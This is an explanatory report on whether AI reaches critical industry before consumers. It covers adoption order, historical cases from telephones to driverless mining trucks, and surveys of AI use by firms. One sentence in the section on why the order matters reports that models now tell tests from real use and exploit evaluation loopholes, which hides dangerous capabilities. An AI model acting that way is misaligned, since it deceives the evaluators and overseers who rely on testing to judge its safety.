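# The order in which AI is deployed in critical business and infrastructure

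## What does it mean for AI to reach industry before consumers?

Advanced artificial intelligence reaches different groups at different times. The company that builds a model can use it internally first, then offer it to a few chosen partners, then sell it to businesses, and open it to the public last. It can also release a chatbot for anyone to try, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022. The order matters most where AI enters services that people depend on, such as electricity, hospitals and payments, because a fault there can do far more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer.

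Whether AI reached industry before consumers depends on what counts as AI. Engineers in critical infrastructure have used statistical models and machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) for many years, as nine government agencies note in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. If a model that forecasts electricity demand counts as AI, industry was clearly first. The disagreement is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks, and especially the large language models behind today's chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, though this figure doesn't measure what they rely on the systems for.

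### Developers, operators and the systems they run

A developer is the company that builds and trains an AI model. An operator is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own business or plant, such as a hospital, bank or water utility. Often a vendor builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to the operator. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies co-wrote, groups its precautions by which of these parties they concern. Engineers also use "operator" for the person at the control desk, and some AI researchers use it for the person who directs an AI system. For questions of deployment, the organisation matters most because it decides what the system may access.

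Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, transport, health care, communications and payments. In 2001, the United States Congress defined it in law as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The US standards institute, NIST, uses nearly the same words in its glossary entry *critical infrastructure*. Yet the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, still lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure as an enduring concern. One difficulty is that the definition doesn't specify how severe an impact must be to count as "debilitating". It also covers systems and assets rather than tasks. A power company's chatbot that answers questions about the canteen menu is AI in a critical-infrastructure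 firm, but it is not AI in a high-stakes setting. A high-stakes setting is a use where a failure can cause death, large financial loss or the interruption of an essential service.

Inside such a firm, the most important distinction is between office computers and operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A firm can use AI throughout its head office without using any in its substations. Engineers commonly divide a plant's systems into levels using the Purdue Model. Sensors, motors and valves are at level 0, the controllers that drive them at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partner agencies say language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant, and predictive models at lower levels.

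An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft, and may then book the meeting it proposed. Agents are usually language models with access to outside tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for software built on AI models that acts within some environment, even if it asks for approval before every action.

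Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before, or without, releasing it to others. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value, though only inside the organisation that created it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some of these models are later released to the public and others never leave the company. Some definitions also include use by a few outside experts to whom the company gives access.

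Finally, safety assurance is the tests, analyses and reviews that give grounds for believing a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence needed depends on that use. In a power station or a chemical works, safety means freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people or damage property. Before releasing a model, developers often test for different risks, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model can pass every test of that kind without giving a plant manager any grounds for believing it is safe to use with a boiler.

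### Access, stakes and authority

The claim that AI is reaching industry first may be about who has the system, what they use it for, or how much they let it do. People conflate these, but one can easily be true without the others.

The order of access is the sequence in which users receive a system. A developer's own staff often receive it first, and they are neither consumers nor industry in the ordinary sense. Access is also not the same as use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress that adoption means people using software, and that even a free product released to everyone overnight takes time to change how people work.

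The order of stakes concerns whether a system enters low-consequence or high-consequence uses first. Stakes depend on the use, so the same model can do low-stakes work when it answers questions about the canteen menu and high-stakes work when it answers questions about a drug dose. With internal deployment, the first people to get access can be doing high-stakes work from the start. Kwon and Casper point out that developers may give their internal models permissions that no outside customer gets, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs, and may use versions that comply with any request.

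In order of increasing authority, an AI system can advise, act after a person approves, or act alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts earlier scales of this sort, including Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea remote control and the car industry's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels named after the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator who directs the work. As the agent takes over more, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who steps in at specified risky points, and finally an observer who monitors. The same label can mean different things on different scales. Feng's consultant is a human advising an agent that has the initiative, whereas *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also sets out a scale by Morris and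 colleagues in which the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues treat an AI agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, so autonomy does not rise automatically as models improve. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools may stop constantly to ask. For anyone responsible for physical equipment, it matters both what the system can control and who must approve its actions beforehand.

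### An electricity company

Suppose that an electricity company has a partnership with a developer and receives a new language model six months before the public. Its engineers use the model to search forty years of equipment manuals and fault reports. An engineer asks which setting suits a certain transformer, the software returns a page from the manual, and she reads the page before she does anything. If it is the wrong page, she has lost ten minutes. The software runs on the office network and has no connection to the control room. So the company is near the front in access, but its use is low-stakes and the system only advises. (The use stays low-stakes only as long as the engineers do read the page. If they begin to act on a one-line summary while standing next to live equipment, the stakes have changed and the software has not.)

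Three years later, the company copies sensor readings out of its substations every night, and an AI system uses them to recommend which transformers to inspect. The system still only advises, but the stakes are higher, because if it misses a failing transformer and the crew trusts its list, a district may lose power. Some years later, the company lets a system draft switching plans, the sequences in which breakers open and close so that crews can work on a dead line, and an engineer checks and approves each plan. The company may never let a system operate the breakers alone.

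One of the utility's customers gets the same model on his phone half a year later. Within a week he has an agent ordering his groceries and paying for them without asking him. He got access later and his use is low-stakes, but he has given the model far more authority than the utility has.

A newspaper could truthfully report that a power company had a model before the public did, even though AI would not be running the grid for many more years.

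### Three rival claims

In *Power to the people*, Karpathy writes that transformative technologies usually reach governments and armies first, then corporations, and then individuals. The industry-first claim is that AI will follow the same path, and that critical businesses and infrastructure will put it to serious use before households do.

Karpathy believes language models reversed the usual path by reaching consumers first. In his view, individuals immediately got a cheap and capable tool and have had most of the benefit, while corporations and governments lag behind.

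The claim that safety-critical uses come last applies to tasks, regardless of who performs them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns, often backed by regulation, slow the spread of AI wherever errors have serious consequences, and they expect this to continue.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. The consumers-first claim is about access and benefit, while the safety-critical-last claim is about stakes, so both could be true. The industry-first claim is less clear because it could mean that industry gets early access to AI, comes to depend on it early, or lets it control equipment early. The electricity company would support the claim on the first reading and count against it on the third. The relevant evidence also depends on the reading. Chatbot subscription figures are evidence about access but don't show whether AI controls any pumps, and a list of firms with early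 access to a model doesn't show what those firms do with it.

### Why the order matters

Early users find the faults that developers missed. Developers are likely to miss some because testing before release has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected. Many missed faults are more ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns, but this had no serious consequences.

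They also describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the model relied on a doctor's earlier judgement, which would not be available when the tool was needed. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The developers' tests failed to catch the fault in both cases, but the first people exposed to it were search engine users in one case and patients with infections in the other.

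Who uses an AI system first also affects who hears about its faults. A public release brings complaints from users, analysis by outside researchers and attention from journalists. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers are likely to discover safety problems in internal systems only after something has failed, and that meanwhile more of their staff build those systems into their daily work.

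Some uses are hard to reverse. The electricity company could remove its manual search in an afternoon, but nobody can undo the damage to a burnt-out transformer, and a deleted record may be impossible to recover. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise starting agents on low-risk tasks and ask for human approval, particularly for actions that have a high impact or are difficult to undo. Dependence builds up more slowly and is easier to overlook. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The Australian guidance also describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems and checks the permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and accept its actions without checks. The company then can't switch it off without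 disrupting whatever depends on it.

When AI reaches industry first, it affects people who did not choose it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but a household cannot pick the software that balances its grid and probably does not know what it is. Where AI acts directly on equipment, problems can escalate before staff notice, and CISA and its partners add that tighter coupling between automated actions raises the risk of one failure setting off others. Financial markets had an episode of this kind in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated high-frequency trading is widely thought to have played a part. Savers whose pension funds held those shares had no say in which algorithms traded them. New curbs on trading followed the crash.

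## Did earlier networked and autonomous technologies reach industry before households?

The industry-first claim rests largely on history. Karpathy cites electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS, and reasons that a new technology is usually scarce, needs a lot of capital and takes special expertise to use. The telephone, computers and most machines that move by themselves did reach industry first, but electricity spread through homes and factories at about the same pace, and driver assistance in cars went straight to private buyers.

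The lag between industry and households depends on whether one measures to the first household or to the typical one. A few rich families had telephones almost as soon as the first offices did, but most families waited decades, so the lag for the same technology can be close to zero or half a century.

### The telephone

Pike (1989), in *Kingston Adopts the Telephone*, compared the early telephone books of Kingston, Ontario, with the city's street directories to find out who the subscribers were and where their telephones were. The first line, in 1879, ran from the mental asylum to its superintendent's house. By 1883, seven years after the telephone was invented, the city had 107 telephones, and 77 per cent of them were in workplaces. That share fell to 61 per cent in 1901 and 42 per cent in 1911. Homes overtook workplaces only between 1901 and 1911, and even then only about 15 per cent of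 Kingston's households had a telephone.

The subscribers of 1883 look a lot like a list of critical businesses. Of the 97, 55 were in manufacturing, finance and sales. Another 37 were in health, transport and communications, or defence and public order, among them the police station, the court-house and the barracks. Many of the telephones in private houses were really business telephones as well. In 1891, 111 subscribers had one at home, and Pike estimates that 71 of them kept it mainly for work, because they were doctors who saw patients there, for example, or had a second telephone at the office. (He is inferring motives from addresses, and he admits that this takes some guesswork.)

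Britain followed a similar course. Milne's *British Business and the Telephone, 1878-1911* recounts that Glasgow's first exchange was for physicians, pharmacists and hospitals, and that exchanges for stockbrokers and lawyers soon followed. Many firms also ran private wires between their own premises. One Glasgow cab company estimated that it used 200 miles of wire to link its offices, and it rang each of them at eight every morning. Americans made almost 8 million calls a day in 1900, mostly for business, according to PBS's *Telephones*.

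Households took much longer to adopt the telephone. Purple Motes' *structural change boosts business communications* (2010) reports that 33 per cent of American households had one in 1920 and 92 per cent in 1979. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* show that about one in five households still had no telephone in 1960, and that in Mississippi more than half had none.

The first telephone users had money and a reason to call one another. In the 1880s a year's rental cost about a tenth of what a Canadian factory worker earned. The price had fallen by 1900, but a year's service would still have cost a newly hired telephone operator in Kingston five weeks' pay. Bell's managers also assumed that people on low incomes had no use for a telephone, although some residents of poor districts in Toronto were asking for one around 1900. The company's advertisements were about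 business and household convenience, and its executives disapproved of people who used the line to chat. Pike cites the sociologist Claude Fischer's explanation that many of these men had come from the telegraph industry and thought the telephone served the same purposes as the telegraph. So part of the delay was a commercial decision.

### Electric power

Electricity is the first item on Karpathy's list and the one that fits worst. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that in 1899 electricity lit 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the power capacity that drove factory machinery. Both figures then took roughly two decades to reach 50 per cent. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) reports that nearly 70 per cent of homes had an electricity connection in 1929, slightly above the electric share of power in the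 median manufacturing industry.

Households and industry adopted electricity without waiting for each other, partly because they wanted it for different purposes. Homes, shops and offices wanted light, mostly in the evening, which left the generators idle during the day. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the Edison company therefore encouraged factories to buy motors. In this case, industry used the spare daytime capacity of a network that already existed for lighting.

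Devine also explains why factories took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if the engine failed, the whole factory could stop. The first motors, from about 1883, replaced the steam engine but left the shafts and belts in place. Next, factories gave each group of machines a short shaft and its own motor. Later, they put a motor on every machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

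The first firms to adopt electric motors weren't the biggest users of power. In 1889 printers and publishers had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing, because they needed clean, steady and easily controlled power. Small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, so a workshop that needed little power could save money by switching to electricity. Large mills with efficient engines couldn't make the same saving and usually stayed with steam unless they could bring in cheap power from a distance. In 1900 steam still supplied around 80 per cent of the power for factory machinery.

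In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute most of the delay in factory electrification to steam plants that still worked, which manufacturers had little to gain from scrapping. Electrification sped up in the 1920s, once electricity rates had fallen and firms were building new factories. The electric share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, finds that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

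Among homes, the main divide in electrification was between town and country. Just before the Second World War, nearly 80 per cent of American homes used electric light, according to IEEE REACH (2018), a history project of the engineers' association, but the rate was far lower on farms. Farmhouses were so far from the nearest cable that connecting one could cost as much as connecting a whole city street.

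### Computers, airline bookings and the internet

Computers reached large organisations long before households. The US Census Bureau accepted its first UNIVAC in 1951, and in the same year the British catering firm J. Lyons began to run bakery accounts on a computer it had built for itself. Households could not buy a ready-made personal computer until 1977. About 8 per cent of American households had one in 1984, and about half did in 2000.

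*Better Future through AI*, by Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019), divides this history into four phases: technical standards, ease of use for business, spread to consumers, and finally a place in the background, like plumbing. They expected AI to follow the same phases, but ChatGPT reached the public three years later, before the first two were complete. They also write that only a handful of people in research institutions had access to computing until the early 1970s, which overlooks the banks, insurers and airlines that already relied on it. Business use was uneven, however. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of all capital by 1975 in six of the 62 industries they cover, while some other industries did little with computers until after 1985.

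The public depended on airline reservation systems long before it could use them. American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, a central computer that tracked every seat on every flight, and by 1964 it handled all of the airline's bookings. Only the airline's staff could use it, but passengers already relied on it for their seats. Travel agents got terminals in 1976, home computer users could look up flights through online services from the mid-1980s, and the website Travelocity opened in 1996. The airline had trained clerks, a building full of expensive machines and a strong reason to pay for them, since it lost money on empty seats and lost customers through double bookings.

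The internet began in 1969 as a research network funded by the US defence department, and for two decades it served mainly universities, laboratories and the armed forces. So the first part of Karpathy's sequence holds. Rules restricted commercial traffic on the publicly funded part of the network until the early 1990s. After those rules ended, firms came online before households, but only by a few years. By 2000 about four in ten American households had a connection, and a year later about half did. Many households already owned a computer by then and nearly all had a telephone line, so they had already paid most of the cost of getting online.

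### Factory robots and driverless trains

The gap between industrial and household adoption is wider for machines that move by themselves than for telephones and computers. These machines can hurt someone directly, whereas a telephone or computer passes on information and a person usually decides what to do with it.

General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in New Jersey in 1961. It was a heavy mechanical arm that lifted hot metal parts out of a casting machine, a job that was dangerous for people. The arm repeated a stored series of movements and could not detect a person in its way, so factories came to fence off such machines and train the few workers who went inside. The first household robots to sell in large numbers were vacuum cleaners, starting in 2002. The 41-year gap is a slightly misleading measure of the lag, because households got a different kind of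 machine, so light and slow that it did no harm when it bumped into a chair or an ankle.

Driverless trains have no household version, but they carried the public from the first day. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, the trains drove themselves between stations with a member of staff in the cab. Kobe in Japan opened a line without drivers in 1981, and Lille in France did so in 1983. Passengers needed no training. A metro operator owns the track, the trains and the signals, and in Lille it also installed platform-edge doors to keep passengers off the line.

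Old metro lines, like old factories, have been slow to convert. Paris opened a new driverless line in 1998 but did not finish converting its oldest line, which dates from 1900, until 2012. The operator had to add platform doors and new signalling while the line kept carrying passengers.

### The mining truck

Driverless mining trucks are probably the best evidence for the claim that industry adopts autonomous machines before households. According to Robotics and Automation News (2018), the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began a trial in 2005 with Codelco, Chile's state copper company, and Codelco put the trucks into commercial service in January 2008. Rio Tinto followed later that year at an iron ore mine in Western Australia, where it runs its trucks from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. Codelco's Gabriela Mistral mine had a fleet of 20 trucks in the 320-ton class, and International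 Mining describes it as the first mine in the world where every haul truck was autonomous.

In 2008, nobody could buy a car that drove itself through a town. The self-driving truck was possible because a mine's operator can control what the truck encounters, and can send people home if they behave unpredictably. The designers of a driverless car don't have that control over a city street, where the car may meet a child chasing a ball, a cyclist going the wrong way, or a policeman waving traffic through a red light. They can't list everything that might appear, so the car has to recognise what it sees and predict what each thing will do next.

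A mining company can largely control what its driverless trucks encounter. It typically marks off the area where the trucks work and controls every entrance. Anyone who enters has been trained and has agreed to the site's rules. Every vehicle with a driver, such as a grader or a water cart, carries a satellite positioning unit and a radio, so the control system can track where it is and where it's heading. Vehicles without this equipment stay out or enter with an escort.

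The company also owns the roads. Its staff survey them for a digital map and update it as the pit changes shape. The control system gives each truck a route from the digger to the crusher, sets its speed, and reserves the next stretch of road so that no other truck can enter it. The truck follows the route by satellite positioning and uses its own sensors mainly to check for obstacles.

That leaves a short list of surprises, such as a fallen rock, a person on foot who should not be there, or a vehicle whose radio has failed. The truck can respond to all of them by stopping and waiting for a person to look, so it does not have to tell them apart. It also stops if it loses contact with the control system. The designers have therefore replaced most of the recognising and predicting with rules about who may enter.

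Stopping is a workable response only because it wastes little time and is fairly safe inside the mine's fence. Suppose that each of 20 trucks stops unnecessarily twice in a twelve-hour shift, and that each stop takes five minutes to clear. The mine loses 200 minutes out of 240 truck-hours, or about 1.4 per cent of its hauling time. The manager can measure that loss and decide whether the saving in drivers is worth more. A car that stopped dead twice a day on a motorway would sooner or later cause a pile-up, and the people in the cars behind would have had no part in the decision to accept that risk.

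Driverless trucks are still dangerous on a fenced site. A 320-ton truck can crush a pickup, and the two share the site whenever people come in to repair a road or move a digger. The truck's equipment is designed for a site where every vehicle is tracked and every road is mapped, so it may not keep people safe if a driver turns off a tracking unit or someone leaves a new road off the map. Safety therefore depends on the site as much as on the truck, and a company cannot assume that the same truck will be safe in a quarry with different roads and a gap in the fence.

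Even so, the trucks spread slowly at first. Komatsu had a little over 130 of them at work ten years after the first deployment, by the count that International Mining gives. The total passed 525 by mid-2022, according to Engineering News' *Mine gains autonomous fleet*, and Mining Magazine's *Komatsu hits autonomous haulage milestone* later put it above 750. (These figures seem to come from Komatsu, which has trucks to sell, and they leave out its competitors.)

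Codelco tested autonomous trucks at its Radomiro Tomic mine before it sent the first fleet to Gabriela Mistral, a new mine that opened in 2008. International Mining reports that Radomiro Tomic was still using mainly conventional trucks some 14 years later, when Codelco was preparing tests there and at a third mine for 2022. Codelco had a working fleet, a good record and full control of its sites, yet it waited well over a decade before moving to introduce the trucks at other mines. It seems to have acted much like the factory owners who electrified when they built a new plant but otherwise left the old one alone.

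### Driver assistance in private cars

Driver assistance went to private motorists without any long period of industrial use. In 1958 Chrysler sold cruise control, which holds a car at a steady speed. In the 1990s carmakers added sensors to help keep a set distance from the car in front, and in 2015 Tesla sent its customers a software update that let their cars steer on a motorway. Aircraft had used autopilots for decades by then, but professional pilots operated them.

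Driver-assistance systems in consumer cars were sold under almost none of the conditions that made the mining truck possible. Owners had no special training, the roads were open to everybody, and an accident could injure people who had never heard of the system. Carmakers could sell these systems because the driver remained in charge. The software handled part of the driving, and the law and the owner's manual left the driver responsible for watching the road and taking over. Carmakers in effect avoided the problem of driving on open roads by leaving the hard part to the customer. That works only if drivers pay attention, and they have less reason to do so when the system drives well most of the time.

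Driverless cars have followed a path closer to the truck's. When Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it owned the cars, employed people to monitor them, and limited them to an area it had mapped. But it could not keep pedestrians out of that area, and the industry already knew the danger because a test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

The table puts the cases side by side. Most of the dates are for the United States, and the lags are approximate.

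| Technology | First users | Later users | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Businesses, doctors and public institutions, from the late 1870s | A third of US households by 1920 | About 40 years |
| Electric light | Offices, shops and rich homes, from about 1880 | Nearly 70% of US homes connected by 1929 | Almost none to the first homes; up to 50 years to most |
| Electric motors in factories | Printers and textile makers, from 1883 | Half of factory power by about 1919 | About 35 years, within industry |
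| Computers | Government and large firms, from 1951 | Households from 1977; half of them by 2000 | 26 years to the first homes; about 50 to half |
| Airline reservations by computer | Airline staff, by 1964 | Travel agents in 1976; the public from the mid-1980s | 12 years, then about 10 more |
| Internet | Military-funded researchers, from 1969 | Firms and households in the 1990s | About 20 years to both |
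| Robots | A car factory, in 1961 | Household vacuum cleaners, from 2002 | About 40 years, for a different machine |
| Driverless metros | City transport operators, from 1981 | Passengers, from the first day | None |
| Driverless vehicles | Mines, from 2008 | Public taxi rides, from 2020 | 12 years |
| Driver assistance | Private motorists, from 1958 | No industry-first stage | None |

### Why industry went first where it did

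Firms often have a more valuable use than households for the same equipment, which helps explain why they adopt it first. High prices also kept many households from buying telephones, computers and robots, but rich households could afford them. The value of the equipment varied even among businesses. Milne describes two Glasgow shipbroking firms that shared a managing clerk and used the telephone all day. They spent £340 a year on telephones in the 1890s and thought it good value. A commission agent in the same city, who had 400 customer accounts but used the telephone less, would not pay £10.

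Households adopted the personal computer no faster than they had adopted electricity, even though computer prices fell much further. Jovanovic and Rousseau calculate that computers became cheaper by a factor of about 10,000 relative to consumer prices after 1960, against a factor of about 10 for electricity over a longer period. They find this puzzling and suspect that the main obstacle was the effort of learning to use a computer. They also suggest that a rapid fall in prices can itself delay adoption, because a buyer who waits a year gets a much better machine.

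The second cause is the need for trained staff. The telegraph stayed mostly with governments and businesses because it needed an expert at each end to turn words into dots and dashes. The need for trained staff also explains why SABRE and the factory robot went to industry first. But it can't be necessary for industry to go first, because anyone could talk into a telephone and homes still waited decades for one. Carmakers sold driver assistance even though drivers needed some training and mostly didn't get it.

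Closed sites matter a lot for autonomous machines but hardly at all for networks. Robots, metros and mining trucks all depended on keeping strangers away from the machine. A telephone becomes more valuable as more people join the network, so isolation was a drawback that early subscribers put up with. Private wires were an exception, and some firms kept them after exchanges arrived. This distinction seems the most useful one for AI, because a language model that answers questions behaves like a networked service, while one that moves equipment has the same problems as a mining truck. Closed sites also led engineers to build many plant control networks with almost no security, because they assumed no outsider could ever connect.

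The mine, the metro and the factory each have a single owner who pays for much of what goes wrong. That owner can weigh the cost of an accident or stoppage against the savings from the new technology, and can change the roads, the rules and the machine together. This makes adoption possible but not necessarily fast, because the owner also has to pay to replace equipment that still works. That expense slowed adoption in steam-powered factories, on the oldest Paris metro line and, probably, at Codelco's other mines. The owner's losses may also be smaller than everyone else's. If a robot injures a worker or a metro train hits someone, the victim bears most of the harm, whatever the company pays in compensation.

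The case for an existing safety regulator is weaker than I would expect from the other four. Railways and mines had inspectors before they had autonomous machines, so operators at least knew whom they had to convince. But General Motors installed the Unimate nine years before Congress created a federal workplace safety agency. Cars in the United States have had a safety regulator since the late 1960s, yet driver assistance still reached untrained drivers, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles and do not need approval before selling each new feature. A regulator's requirements seem to matter more than its existence. Other kinds of regulation had clearer effects on timing. The British Post Office used its licensing powers to restrict public telephones and protect its telegraph business, which left British households with fewer places to make a call.

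None of the five causes explains every case. A closed site and a single owner together come closest to explaining the cases of machines that move, and the value of heavy use comes closest for networks.

### How far to trust the pattern

Lists like Karpathy's contain the technologies people remember, which are those that became widespread. Thousands of industrial processes never left the factory, so they have no household lag. Bicycles, home cameras and games consoles went to consumers from the start and rarely appear on such lists, perhaps because nobody thinks of them as transformative. A list that starts from famous military inventions will make it look as if technology begins with the military. The ten rows above are also a selection, and adding several consumer gadgets would make industry look less dominant.

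Some rich households also adopted new technologies as early as industry did, or before many firms. The banker J. P. Morgan had electric light in his New York house, powered by his own generator, in 1882, the same year Edison opened his first central power station in the city. Early car buyers were mostly wealthy individuals who drove for pleasure, and many firms kept delivering goods by horse for years afterwards. In both cases, wealth seems to have mattered more than whether the buyer was a business.

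Some of the measurements have a built-in bias towards industry. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of electricity to 1894, when it reached about 1 per cent of the power in the median manufacturing industry, and count the years homes took from then. Starting from the opening of Edison's power station instead would add twelve years to that count. Pike's evidence comes from one small city where people could walk almost anywhere, which may have made a telephone less useful at home. Milne relies heavily on witnesses to parliamentary inquiries, many of whom had a stake in the outcome, and notes that it is far easier to find out who had a telephone than how they used it.

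The lag also varies between countries, and adoption can reverse. British factories adopted large-scale electric power later than American ones but had caught up by the end of the 1930s, which David and Wright attribute to the advantage of copying a technology that others had already made work. In Canada, telephones had reached about 40 per cent of homes by the mid-1920s, but families gave them up during the Depression, and the share in the early 1940s was no higher than it had been fifteen years earlier.

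In 1999, David and Wright compared electric motors and computers, whose early growth had followed very similar curves. They warned that the resemblance could be a coincidence and that forecasters could not use it to tell how fast computers would spread next, because that depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

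## Did chatbots reverse the order, and which firms adopt AI first?

Karpathy listed earlier technologies to argue that language models had broken the pattern by benefiting individuals first. When he wrote in April 2025, ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. He was right that chatbots reached the public without industry adopting them first. It is harder to tell whether individuals still benefit more than firms. Large firms have since pulled further ahead of small ones in using agents.

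### Why individuals might benefit first

Karpathy gives three reasons. The first is that language models have broad but shallow knowledge and make mistakes. Most people are expert in at most one thing, so a baker can use a chatbot to make sense of a lease or write a small program, which she previously had to pay someone to do. A large company already employs lawyers and programmers, so the chatbot only makes it a bit better at work it could already do.

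His second reason is that organisations have more complicated problems. They have old software that must keep working, security rules, privacy duties and regulators, and an employee can't fit all of that into a prompt. They also have less room for error. An employee who relies on a chatbot may be "one disastrous hallucination away" from losing their job. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. The third reason is inertia, which comes from habits, internal politics, bureaucracy and the effort of retraining a scattered workforce.

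Survey answers from firms that don't use AI fit the second reason fairly well. In the New York Fed's regional surveys in August 2026, more than a third of non-users worried about privacy, security or confidentiality, and a similar share doubted AI's accuracy. Roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills. Non-users cited cost least often. Inertia is harder to test with surveys, because few managers would give it as their reason.

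In 2025 a billionaire used the same chatbot as everyone else, since nobody could pay for a much better one. Karpathy said the reversal could end once money could buy much better performance, because he expected large organisations to then use their resources to get ahead. That has begun to happen. In 2026 developers gave some of their strongest models to selected organisations first, and firms that run agents for hours pay for every step.

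### How many people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. About 18 per cent had in November 2025, and 22 per cent had in July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) uses the July figure. About 117,000 firms answered a longer set of questions over the winter, a response rate of around 10 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

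Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census data with a survey of individuals and a survey of senior executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. In the table, generative AI means models that produce text, images or code.

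| Respondents | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | November 2025; July 2026 | 18%; 22% of firms |
| The same firms, weighted by number of staff | The same | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% of the workforce |
| US individuals | Generative AI outside work | November 2025 | About 50% of the population |
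| US executives | Any AI at the firm, weighted by number of staff | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey's respondents | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents |

At the end of 2025, somewhat more people used AI at home than at work. Both rates had grown by about ten percentage points in a year.

### Why the figures disagree

The surveys count different things, so their results can differ and all be correct. Suppose a town has 100 shops that employ four people each and one hospital that employs 600. The hospital has bought an AI system, which 60 of its staff use. None of the shops has bought one, but 100 shop workers use ChatGPT for work on their own phones. A survey of firms would show that about 1 per cent of them use AI, or 60 per cent if the researchers weighted firms by number of staff. A survey of workers would show that 16 per cent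 use it.

American employment is nearly as concentrated in large firms as it is in the imaginary town. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of all firms and employ 56 per cent of the workforce. He thinks this explains a considerable share of the gap between the surveys. It can't explain the whole gap, because weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure only to 32 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the survey of executives. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI, and that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use.

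Measured AI adoption depends heavily on the wording of the survey question. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for tasks such as advertisements or accounts. The Economic Innovation Group reports that 10 per cent of firms said yes to the old question in September 2025 and 17.3 per cent to the broader one in November. Most of that jump must come from the new wording. Around the same time, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the Census data that AI use at work had slipped to 11 per cent of employees, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. The rate on the new question has risen since then, so the slip looks like a pause at most.

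Some of the difference comes from employees who use consumer tools without their employer's approval or knowledge. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while only 18 per cent used it in a business function. So AI enters some firms through the staff, much as it did in the imaginary shops. Allen doubts that unapproved use still accounts for much of the gap between surveys, since so many executives now report that their firms have adopted AI.

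A firm also counts as a user however little it uses AI. One request to a chatbot in two weeks is enough for the Census question. In the survey of individuals, 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI at work, but 12 per cent had used it daily in the previous week. The executives' most common answer was up to an hour of use a week.

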